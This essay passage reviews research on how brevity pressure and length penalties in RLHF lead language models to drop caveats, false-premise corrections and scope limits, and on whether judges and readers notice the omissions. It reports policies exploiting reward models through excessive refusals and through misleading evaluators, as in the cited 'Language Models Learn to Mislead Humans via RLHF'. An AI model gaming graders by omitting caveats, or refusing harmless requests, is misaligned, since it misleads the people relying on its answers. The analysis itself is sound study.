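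The evidence for that account is thin. Miao and colleagues give examples but don't report whether the penalised policies refused more often than the unpenalised ones. They also list excessive caution among the common ways that policies exploit reward models in general, so the penalty may simply have failed to prevent it. An evaluation of one of the 30 surveyed methods did record refusals. With that method's correction, best-of-n selection refused harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than with the uncorrected reward model.

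A refusal is no more useful to the clinic manager than version B. "I can't advise on patient communications, so please consult a professional" expresses plenty of caution but doesn't mention phone records or the size of the studies. The same policy can also produce both refusals and overconfidence, if it declines some requests and answers the rest without qualification, and a single average for caution would hide both.

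### Prompts that call for a longer answer

Correcting for length can also do harm where people had a reason to want more text. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions, with human preferences between the answers. They split the test pairs by whether the raters had preferred the longer answer, and counted how often each reward model disagreed with the raters.

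| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Errors where raters chose the longer answer | Errors on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Trained on length-balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Length weighted by prompt | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Data balancing and ODIN each more than doubled the errors on pairs where raters preferred the longer answer. Part of that increase follows from how Bu and colleagues split the data. A reward model that favours length will do well on pairs where the longer answer won, whether or not it detects what made that answer better, so any correction will lose some of those successes. The drop in overall accuracy is harder to explain this way. It suggests that some of the preference for length reflected something the raters valued, and that the corrected models couldn't detect it in other ways.

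Bu and colleagues then trained policies against these reward models, starting from Vicuna-7B. Answers averaged 198 tokens before reinforcement learning, 261 after training with the ordinary reward model, and 125 after training with the one based on length-balanced data. On questions where raters had preferred the longer answer, GPT-4o judged the policy from balanced data better than the ordinary one 20% of the time and worse 56% of the time. On the remaining questions, the two were about even, at 30% and 34%. GPT-4o may be biased towards longer answers, which would exaggerate the loss, but that wouldn't easily explain why the loss occurred almost entirely on the first group of questions.

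Bu and colleagues' own method, in the last row of the table, uses a separate output to set how much length should count for each prompt. The resulting policy's responses averaged 228 tokens, and GPT-4o preferred them to the ordinary policy's by 37% to 28%. Most of the experiments used one dataset and one base model, and Bu and colleagues note that not every combination of model and data leads policies to exploit length.

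Length should probably count more in a response's favor when the prompt asks for a plan. That weighting would reduce the penalty for adding a caveat, but it would reduce the penalty for filler by the same amount, so the rest of the reward model would still have to distinguish the two.

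## Which content goes first when an answer is shortened?

The length-penalty experiment in the previous section measured how confident the shorter answers were, but not which sentences had been cut. Evidence on that comes mostly from finished models that researchers asked to be brief or to summarise a text. It shows what shortening removes, but can't show that training against a reward model caused the removal. Most of the studies also tracked only one kind of content, so no single experiment ranks all the kinds by which goes first.

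### Corrections of false premises

Some questions contain a mistake that a good answer has to point out. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) uses 876 such questions, based on satirical articles and misleading forum posts in English, French and Spanish. One asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party wins the elections. The one-word answer "Italy" treats an invented plan as real, while explaining that no such plan exists takes at least a sentence.

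Le Jeune and colleagues gave 17 models either neutral instructions or a request to answer briefly. Three language models judged, by majority vote, whether each answer presented the made-up information as fact. Asking for brevity made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. The other six, which included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, showed no significant change, so a model can answer briefly and still correct a false claim.

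Those models date from 2025 or earlier. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) covers GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet but doesn't compare brief with neutral instructions. Reasoning models in that round were better at rejecting a false claim put to them directly, but they had no advantage when the question assumed the claim was true, which is the kind of question where brevity had hurt performance.

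Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, give a more detailed picture. They put 300 false premises to six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and added one kind of instruction at a time. A judge model separated answers that accepted the premise as fact from answers that accepted it with some sign of doubt. Averaged over the six models, the results are:

| Added to the question | Accepted as fact | Accepted with a hedge |
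|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| A request for brevity | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| A word limit | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| A hint to skip extra commentary | 11.9% | 0.5% |
| All the kinds of instruction together | 34.4% | 2.1% |

When nothing was added to the prompt, nearly two thirds of the answers that accepted a false premise included a hedge, but only about one in nine did under a word limit. Models also corrected fewer false premises under the limit.

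The models behind these averages differed widely. A word limit raised confident acceptance to 24.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and left it at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even with all the conditions combined, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted only 4.0% of the premises as fact.

A second experiment makes it doubtful that lack of space explains the effect. Chen and colleagues varied the word limit from 50 to 3,000 words for four of the models, always with the hint to skip extra commentary. At every limit, the models accepted between 25% and 30% of the premises as fact on average. Without a limit they accepted 17%. Nobody needs to drop a correction to fit an answer into 3,000 words. A limit of any size seems to push the model towards simply producing the requested text, and a correction isn't part of that text. (GPT-5.1 behaved more as one would expect. Its loosest limit did almost no harm.)

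An instruction that does the same harm at 50 words and at 3,000 evidently works through something other than length. A length penalty does work through length, so these results may not fully carry over to training, where a penalty might remove more corrections or fewer.

The models could usually still produce the correction they left out. Chen and colleagues took 134 false premises that Qwen3.5-9B corrected when presented alone but accepted inside a writing task. As the model wrote, they shifted its internal state in a direction computed from its own corrected and uncorrected answers. This restored the correction in 58.2% of cases without giving the model any new information about which premises were false.

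Users can also remove corrections unintentionally by asking for answers without caveats, probably because they want cleaner prose. With the word limit fixed at 50, GPT-5.1 accepted 10.3% of the false premises as fact. Adding an instruction to state everything as fact, without caveats or hedging, raised this to 90.0%.

### Limits on scope

A summary can report a study's result but leave out the people, doses and periods it applies to. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models for this omission. They collected 4,900 summaries, 4,300 from 200 abstracts and 600 from 100 full medical articles.

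A conclusion counted as broad if it dropped the quantities and spoke of a whole category of people or things, moved a past result into the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* gives the example of a treatment that "was effective in this study" becoming one that "is effective".

One of the medical abstracts concluded that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized this as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it added a claim of safety that the conclusion had not made.

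Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% contained a broad conclusion to begin with. The summaries contained them more often, and asking for accuracy mostly made this worse:

| Model | Broad conclusions, simple request | Broad conclusions, told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

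Across all the abstracts, telling the models to avoid inaccuracies multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.9. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to how people who try not to think of something think of it more, though they didn't test the idea. A manager who asks for a careful summary of the evidence on text reminders may therefore get one with broader conclusions. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts in how broad their conclusions were.

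A writer can shorten a text without broadening its conclusions. Experts had summarised the same 100 medical articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, and their conclusions were not significantly broader than the articles'. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If half the expert summaries had contained one, 83% of the models' summaries would have. The experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have broadened the conclusions more often.

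The count is also strict. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" is enough to make a conclusion count as broad, though many readers would draw the same lesson from both. An often trivial change of tense therefore adds as much to the total as the serious loss in the dulaglutide summary.

The broad conclusions often kept words such as "suggests" and "may", so counting hedges would not have revealed that the limits were missing.

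Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that labellers rate precise, hedged answers lower than confident ones that seem widely useful, and that RLHF passes this preference on to models. Their experiment didn't vary training, so it can't test this suspicion, and one of their results complicates it. Setting the models' sampling randomness to zero, which makes them nearly always write the most likely next word, cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. If training had made broad wording the most likely, that setting should have produced more of it. But they used the setting only on some of the older models.

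### Tentative remarks recorded as facts

People also record tentative statements as definite. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared 98 notes that clinicians wrote after consultations against the consultation transcripts. The notes come from two public collections that researchers often use as the correct answer when grading AI-written notes. In one consultation the clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

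All 98 notes differed from their transcripts in at least one way that mattered. In the larger collection, 53 notes contained 1,030 discrepancies, of which 574 (56%) were missing facts. Outright errors were the second most common type. Uncertain statements made to sound certain came third, so they made up at most 22%. Fox and colleagues graded 345 of the discrepancies as critical.

The finding that every note had a problem comes with caveats. The standard was whether the note kept what the transcript had established, and a good clinical note can leave out much of a conversation. But the contusion example doesn't depend on that standard, because "I think" is only two words and the next clinician to read the note would probably want to know that the diagnosis was a guess.

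Notes written by software contain a similar mix of errors. Fox and colleagues cite three earlier audits of AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations. Omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors in those audits. This similarity suggests a possible explanation for the models' tendency that doesn't involve a reward model. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so if people routinely drop "I think" when they condense a conversation, a model can learn to do the same by imitation. Reward training could then strengthen the tendency, weaken it or have no effect on it.

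### Stock warnings

Disclaimers are the easiest caveats to count, yet counts of them differ more than counts of any other kind of content. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked models from several developers 500 questions of the kind that patients type into search engines, and counted statements that the model is not a medical professional or can't give medical advice. These appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models.

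Reward training is one of several possible causes. Developers may have removed these stock phrases deliberately, which they could do as easily by training on example answers as by using a reward. They may also have judged that better models needed fewer warnings. On medical images, Sharma and colleagues found that more accurate models included fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. A company can also print a warning beneath the chat window, where it won't appear in tests that query the model directly.

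The yearly averages also depend on which models they include. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. Sharma and colleagues say they can't attribute the decline to particular changes in the models.

Their count leaves out advice to see a doctor, which models still give. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026), Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues put 227 real patient questions to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers told the patient to consult a professional. The advice was more urgent when the symptoms were more serious, so it carried some information about the patient's case.

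Reis and colleagues also recorded answer length, which most of these studies didn't. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 215 words per answer and Grok 3 averaged 785, yet both gave an explicit or urgent referral in 89% of answers. Across all 908 answers, the correlation between length and the strength of the warning was −0.043, which is practically zero. A referral fits in one sentence, so even a short medical answer evidently has room for it. But the study compared models at their usual lengths and didn't make any of them shorten their answers.

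Other counts vary with the task and the prompt:

- In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays. Sharma and colleagues had found almost none in the late-2024 versions of GPT-4o when they showed it mammograms.
- *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports disclaimers in 82.8% of written answers about low back pain but only 28% of answers about images.
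- In *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* (2025), GPT-4o's answers about Kawasaki disease contained a cautionary statement 1.3% of the time with one style of prompt and around 70% of the time with another.

Changing the prompt can shift the figure by that much, so a trend across different models over four years is weak evidence about the effect of training.

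Losing a stock disclaimer may matter little to the reader. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* (2025) tested both models on ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers to a case that carried a disclaimer had almost no correlation with the share that were potentially harmful, so a patient couldn't have used the disclaimer to tell which answers were dangerous.

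### Rival options

None of these studies measured whether a shortened proposal still mentions the reader's other options. The closest evidence is about claims in general.

In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added trivial restrictions, such as a ban on commas or on the word "the", to 40 requests for explanations, advice and comparisons. Models wrote much shorter answers, although they could have obeyed by rephrasing. GPT-4o listed the factual claims in three small models' unrestricted answers and found only 49.8% of them in the restricted answers.

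On average, the models kept about the same share of claims as of words, so they were cutting substance as well as filler. When the restriction banned bullet points and lists, they kept 89% of the length but only 58% of the claims.

The same restrictions did not consistently harm base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. This suggests that some part of the later training is the cause, but that training usually combines imitation of good answers with learning from preferences, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. Two of the three models also recovered over 90% of the original length when they first answered freely and then rewrote the answer under the restrictions. These two models could therefore write a nearly full-length answer within the restrictions, but didn't when the restrictions applied from the start.

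If claims disappear more or less at random, those that an answer makes only once are the most likely to be lost. If each statement independently has an even chance of surviving, a point made once survives half the time, and a point made twice survives in some form three quarters of the time. Fox and colleagues found that clinical notes corrected against the transcripts repeat about half of the critical facts that a scribe could plausibly get wrong. A proposal tends to repeat its recommendation and mention the rival option only once, so the rival option would be more likely to disappear. Checking this prediction would require counting which claims survive in shortened proposals.

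Which content goes first also depends on how the answer is shortened. *Say Less, Mean Better* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) compared an instruction to answer in about 200 words with a mechanism that makes the model stop early. Without safeguards, the mechanism ended 59.3% of answers mid-sentence or inside an unfinished structure. One model, asked for five examples, stopped partway through the third. An early stop removes whatever comes last. If it came after the second sentence of version A, the manager would still learn about the two small studies, but not about the condition about phone numbers or the rival option.

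The instruction worked better, because the model could plan a short answer from the start. It cut tokens by 45%, and only 0.6% of answers broke off, compared with 5.7% originally. But a judge model marked 22.0% of the answers as incomplete, up from 14.7%. Since fewer answers broke off, the increase must have come from answers that ended properly but left out something the user had asked for. Alyosify and colleagues warn that the judge marks answers as incomplete too readily, so the increase is more reliable than the exact figures. The judge also checked for what the user had requested, so it may have missed dropped alternatives, which few people request when they ask for a plan.

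### When a brief answer is more accurate

Shortening answers can also make them more accurate. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 benchmark problems and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. When Hakim asked four large models to answer these problems in at most 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension, their accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%. Hakim's explanation is that large models elaborate too much, which leads them to make mistakes.

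The size of the gain is partly due to the choice of problems. Hakim selected questions on which large models had done badly with one particular prompt, and almost any new prompt would improve results on such a set. Testing a different prompt that didn't ask for brevity would have shown how much of the gain came from this selection. Hakim also picked the large models partly for their tendency to over-elaborate, and calls the reduction in the gap between large and small models an upper bound. Selection can't account for everything, though, because the gap on reading comprehension grew from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim's explanation is that a model needs some text to connect several sentences of a passage, as those questions require.

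These results are consistent with the losses described above because the two kinds of question need different answers. A school mathematics problem has one correct number, so every sentence beyond the necessary working is another chance to make a mistake, and nobody scores the caveats. The right response to a question with a false premise is longer than the question suggests, so a model under pressure to be brief gives a short, wrong answer.

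If the clinic manager asks "How large a fall in missed appointments did the two studies report?", a model can answer completely with "about a fifth". The reply "send text messages" to the question "How should we cut missed appointments?" looks just as complete, but it omits the condition, the gap in the evidence and the alternative, which are part of the answer.

### How good the evidence is for each kind of content

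| Content | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections of false premises | Le Jeune and colleagues compared brief with neutral instructions; Chen and colleagues added word limits | Strong for instructions to 2025 models, with large differences between models |
| Limits on scope | Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries with the original texts and with expert summaries | Strong for summarising; nobody varied the length |
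| Expressions of doubt | Fox and colleagues found doubt hardened in clinicians' notes; hedged answers became rarer under Chen and colleagues' word limits | Moderate, from two very different settings |
| Stock warnings | Sharma and colleagues found a steep decline; Reis and colleagues found referrals in nearly every answer, whatever its length | Weak, because counts change with the definition and the prompt |
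| Rival options | Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues counted surviving claims of all kinds; Alyosify and colleagues' judge looked for missing parts | Indirect only |
| A single correct answer | Hakim found that brevity raised large models' accuracy | Moderate, on problems selected because large models did badly |

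## Can a grader or a reader notice what was left out?

A proposal usually reads just as smoothly when a condition or an alternative has been left out. A grader can't penalise an omission it misses, so training doesn't push the policy to restore the caveat. A reader who misses the omission can't correct for it and may act on the plan as though it had no limits. Researchers have tested both graders and readers, mostly by removing something on purpose and checking whether they noticed.

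### Finding the missing lines of a poem

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 14 language models could identify missing lines when given an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes. A simple program could find every missing line, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 score of 71.2%, and GPT-4o averaged 42.0%. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the missing lines and seldom names lines that are still there.

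For three of the models, Fu and colleagues also inserted foreign lines into documents instead of deleting lines. In a separate test, they put the marker "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. The results for poems were:

| Model | Inserted lines | Deleted lines | Deleted lines, gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 99.5% | 73.5% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | about 99.5% | 30.2% | 50.4% |
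| Llama 4 Maverick | about 99.5% | 32.8% | 60.7% |

The inserted lines came from Harry Potter, so their style would also have made them stand out in a poem. A false sentence in a business plan would be harder to spot.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on other positions in the text as it writes. The model can attend to an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves no position to attend to. The improvement with markers fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows where each gap is, which would help any searcher.

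The models did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues think this is because a model can keep reciting the original through a long gap until it reaches a surviving line, while scattered single gaps keep interrupting it. A proposal that lacks one clause resembles the harder case. The models all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. Even a perfect score would mean little for proposals, because the test covers only word-for-word deletions and gives the model the original to compare against. Fu and colleagues say it doesn't cover missing evidence or missing steps in an argument.

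### Medical notes with one fact removed

Fox and colleagues, who audited clinicians' notes for the study described in the previous section, also tested whether language models can grade such notes for completeness. They built 500 pairs, each containing a complete note and a copy with one flaw. In 298 pairs the copy lacks a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202 it contains something added or altered. A judge model read each note with the transcript, but without the other note for comparison.

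The eight judge designs combine three choices: whether the instructions mention missing information, whether the judge gives a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answers once or eight times. The last two columns show how often the flawed note scored below the complete one, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Told to check | Answer | Times asked | Added or altered content | Omissions |
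|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes or no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Accuracy | Yes or no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 |
| Accuracy | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 |
| Accuracy | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 |
| Accuracy and completeness | Yes or no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Accuracy and completeness | Yes or no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 |
| Accuracy and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 |
| Accuracy and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 |

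Nobody asked the judges in the first four rows to look for omissions, so their low scores in the last column are unsurprising. The last four rows are more worrying, because those judges were explicitly told to check for missing information and still did little better than chance. Only the best design scored higher on facts graded critical (0.683) than on peripheral ones (0.568).

These figures are directly relevant to training because they compare the score of a text that contains a fact with the score of the same text without it, which is the difference r(A) − r(B) from the first section. When the judge gave a single score for accuracy and completeness, both notes got the same score in 63% of the omission pairs. The complete note scored higher in 27% and lower in 10%.

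When two proposals are tied, even a small length penalty determines which one scores higher. At 4 points per 100 tokens, including the clause about two small studies lowers the score by 0.52 points, as calculated earlier. If the grader gives no credit for the clause and beta is 0.1, the odds of keeping it fall by a factor of exp(5.2), or about 180. A clause that appeared in half the proposals would then appear in about one in 180.

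A reward model trained on comparisons might do better than these judges. Its scores are finer, so exact ties would be rare, and they have no maximum that a complete answer might already have reached. It could also give an answer credit for including a caveat without detecting that the other answer lacks it. But the judges here could also have scored the complete note higher for including the fact, and they mostly didn't.

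Outside an experiment, a judge sees only one version and must decide whether to flag it. The two designs that gave a yes-or-no answer on accuracy and completeness flagged 40% and 42% of the incomplete notes, but also 32% of the complete ones. A policy trained against such a grader would often lose reward for an answer with nothing missing, and might learn to add boilerplate. The best design in the table had a false-alarm rate of 6.5%, but it flagged only 8.3% of the incomplete notes.

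Fox and colleagues then tried to improve the judges. One judge, in commercial use, had been instructed that omissions are not errors. Deleting that instruction slightly lowered its result on omissions, from 0.518 to 0.505, while telling it to report significant omissions raised the result to 0.556. Asking eight times instead of once added 0.036 on average. An automated search for better prompts produced no gain on notes it hadn't used. Letting judges reason before answering helped more, raising one judge's result from 0.570 to 0.670 on a subset of the notes, but it also improved detection of added content, so the gap between detecting omissions and detecting additions remained. Listing the facts in the transcript and checking each against the note helped in part. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9% of incomplete notes and 6.2% of complete ones.

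Omissions were hardest to detect when the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The best design scored 0.526 on these, close to chance. The other mention was nearly always under a different heading, so a clinician reading only the section where the fact belonged would miss it. A long proposal could similarly lose a caveat if it kept the limits of the evidence in a background section but dropped them from the recommendation.

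The lead author works at Composo, a company that sells AI evaluation tools, and the authors designed one of the two methods that check facts individually, so they have a commercial interest in showing that ordinary judges fail. However, the judge that scored 0.518 comes from their own product, and they released the notes, prompts and judgments for others to check. A judge from the Gemini family showed the same pattern, scoring 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions in the two designs they tried. It was also better at flagging single notes. With one of the designs, it flagged about 20% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 2% of the complete ones.

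Because artificial omissions may differ from natural ones, Fox and colleagues ran the best of the eight judge designs on 261 notes from three commercial AI scribes. The judge flagged 29.9% of the notes in which a separate panel of models had confirmed an omission, and 9.8% of those in which the panel had found none. It did better than on the artificial pairs, probably because real notes tend to lack several facts at once, but it still missed most of the incomplete notes.

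### Why missing items survive a review

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general explanation that doesn't depend on how language models work. A reviewer who could judge perfectly whether any given item belongs on a list could check the items already there and remove the wrong ones. But to restore a missing item, the reviewer would first have to think of it. Even perfect judgment can't assure the reviewer that the list is complete, unless they know how many items it should have or can check every possible candidate.

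A reviewer who checks Version B of the clinic proposal sentence by sentence finds nothing wrong, because each sentence is true. But the proposal leaves out the option of phoning only patients who have missed a visit before. To notice the omission, the reviewer has to think of that option, which was the proposal writer's job.

Chen and colleagues tested this with 240 answer keys, each listing the words that can have a certain meaning. They added two wrong words to a key or removed two right ones, then asked a model to correct it. They also gave the models unaltered keys.

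| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words restored | Words added per unaltered key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The two smaller models caught wrong words six to seven times as often as they restored missing ones. The largest model restored more missing words, but it also added over five words to keys that needed none. Some of those additions may have been valid, because the keys came from WordNet, a dictionary database that leaves out some real synonyms.

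A second test removed that ambiguity. GPT-5.1 received 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a key listing the words that supposedly fit. It caught 94.3% of the wrong entries and restored 63.6% of the missing ones. But it also removed words from 64.0% of the correct keys and added words to 54.4%. Subtracting these false alarm rates leaves 30 percentage points for wrong entries and 9 for missing ones, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test therefore didn't clearly show that the model could find missing words, even though it was given every candidate word.

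More reasoning might fix the failures on this test. When GPT-5.1 wrote such lists itself, turning on reasoning raised its F1 from 0.673 to 0.976, presumably because it could apply the rule to one word after another. There is no comparable rule for generating the conditions and rival options that belong in a plan. Writing tests for computer programs also lacks such a rule, and on that task reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 considerably but did not help GPT-5.1.

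The argument also applies to checklists for rubric rewards. If one model drafts a checklist and another reviews it, the reviewer can easily remove a doubtful criterion but is much less likely to add one that is missing. Repeated rounds of such review would make the criteria more precise, but the same caveats would still earn no credit. Chen and colleagues describe a production system that included such a review stage and had scored 43,227 items. Among the errors in its answer keys, omissions outnumbered wrong inclusions by ten to one, although that count relied on a model's judgments.

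### What people catch

People may not share the models' particular difficulty with omissions. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro, Handley and colleagues planted mistakes in AI-drafted replies to patients and had physicians review the drafts. The physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. On average, they missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to the PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

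One possible explanation is that physicians learn in training what a safe reply to a patient has to mention, so they already have a list of possible omissions in mind. That would be consistent with Chen and colleagues' argument. A clinic manager reading about appointment reminders may have no such list. A single study of one profession can't establish how people in general compare, and the equal rates aren't reassuring because both are so low.

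*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that people reported fewer of an answer's factual mistakes when it sounded more certain. Removing a caveat usually makes a proposal sound more certain, so it could both take away information and make the reader less inclined to look for problems.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training on human feedback raised people's approval of answers more than it raised correctness, and that people accepted more wrong answers afterwards. The study examined wrong answers, not missing caveats. But because the policy is rewarded for approval, any flaw that evaluators tend to miss can spread in the same way. Omissions may be one such flaw, since the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study missed most of them.

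Demanding material may make evaluators less careful. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers. They also frequently confused criteria such as correctness and relevance. The rounds also used different scoring forms, so density may not be the only cause.

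### Reading with and without a source

The model reviewers in these experiments all had something to check the text against. Fu and colleagues supplied the original document, Fox and colleagues the transcript, and Chen and colleagues a definition or a rule. A reward model that scores the clinic proposal normally has only the manager's question and the proposal itself, and the manager has only the proposal and what they already know. The experiments may therefore overstate how often a reward model or a manager would notice a missing caveat.

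Results from human readers are similar. In one study cited by Fox and colleagues, clinicians who had the source document caught 50.4% of omissions. Biro and colleagues' physicians, who did not have one, caught a quarter to a third. But radiologists looking for missing words in reports caught 61.8% on average, in a task where the report itself contained enough clues. The tasks differ too much for these figures to show how much a source helps.

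Whether a reader can notice a missing caveat without a source depends on the kind of caveat. The manager knows that the clinic's contact records are ten years old, and could work out that text reminders need current numbers. They might also think of phoning fewer patients. But they could not work out from version B that its figure comes from two small urban studies, or how uncertain the model was. They could learn about the studies only by reading them or from a writer who had. Readers therefore depend most on the writer for caveats about gaps in the evidence and degrees of doubt.

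A reader could still learn something from silence if the model reliably mentioned serious limits. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of plans have one. If the model states it 95% of the time, a plan that mentions none has a 7% chance of hiding one:

0.6 × 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4) ≈ 0.07

If training has cut the rate to 7.6%, the figure for A's caveats at a beta of 0.04 in the first section, the chance is 58%, almost the same as before the manager read anything. The two proposals without the caveat could be word for word identical. To tell which situation applies, the manager would need to know how often the model leaves out limits it should have stated, which can't be learned from the proposal.

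## How do missing caveats change which proposal a person picks?

A manager has to choose between proposals even when they can't tell whether a proposal lacks a caveat. The harm from a missing caveat depends partly on what the rival proposals leave out.

### Three plans

Suppose the clinic manager receives three proposals. Plan A replaces the booking system, plan B sends text reminders, and plan C has staff phone patients who have missed a visit. (These plans are separate from versions A, B and C of the earlier proposal, which all recommended texting.) The figures are invented and are in thousands of dollars a year.

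| Plan | Apparent value | Risk | Expected cost of the risk | True expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40% chance of losing 12 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| B | 8 | 10% chance of losing 10 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 6 | None | 0 | 6 |

A manager who reads about the risks and cares about the average result picks plan B, worth 7. Without the caveats, the manager compares 10, 8 and 6 and picks plan A, worth 5.2, which is 1.8 less. Plan A is the worst of the three, so the manager does worse than by picking at random, which would yield about 6.1 on average.

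Equal omissions would do less damage, because they wouldn't change how the plans rank. If each proposal left out an expected cost of 3, the true values would be 7, 5 and 3, and plan A would still be the right choice. The manager could still go wrong by adopting a plan when none is worth adopting. If each proposal left out a cost of 11, the true values would be −1, −3 and −5. The manager should reject all three plans, but would adopt plan A and expect to gain 10.

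The manager picks the wrong one of two plans when the difference in their omitted costs is larger than the apparent lead of the plan that looks better. The loss is that difference minus the apparent lead. For plans A and B, the omitted costs differ by 3.8 and the apparent lead is 2, so the manager loses 1.8.

Deleting every caveat treats the text of the three proposals alike but helps them unequally. Plan A, the riskiest, looks better by 4.8 and plan B by 1, while plan C looks no better.

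Choosing the best-looking plan also tends to select the one whose proposal leaves out the most. If ten plans had the same true value, the one that looked best would be the one whose proposal omitted the largest drawback. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes the same effect in auctions, where a bidder is more likely to win after overestimating what the item is worth. Economists call this the winner's curse.

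### Proposals that never reach the reader

Some systems discard drafts before a person sees any of them, for instance through best-of-n sampling. The proposals the person sees can then lack caveats even if the policy writes caveats fairly often.

Suppose the policy writes twelve drafts, three of which state serious limits, and the system shows the manager three of the twelve. If the system picked at random, the manager would see at least one draft that states serious limits 62% of the time. If the system picks the highest-scoring drafts and the reward model scores those three below the other nine, the manager never sees one. A reward model that favoured specific caveats would make the manager more likely to see such drafts, but there is little evidence on how reward models score specific caveats.

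The filter can also remove a whole plan. Suppose the draft for plan B states its 10% risk, the draft for plan A omits its own, and the system shows only the two highest-scoring drafts. If the caveat pushes plan B into last place, the manager chooses between plans A and C. Even a manager who guessed plan A's risk could do no better than plan C, worth 6, because plan B was never shown.

Drafts from one policy can also all omit the same risk. Suppose a policy mentions a certain risk in a tenth of its drafts. If the drafts varied independently, all ten drafts in a batch would omit it 35% of the time. But the policy may omit the risk for a reason that applies to every draft, such as not having been trained on the relevant studies. If it mentions the risk in every draft for a tenth of prompts and in none for the rest, a batch of ten drafts, or even a hundred, will omit it entirely 90% of the time.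 Agreement among the drafts then adds no evidence that the plan is safe.

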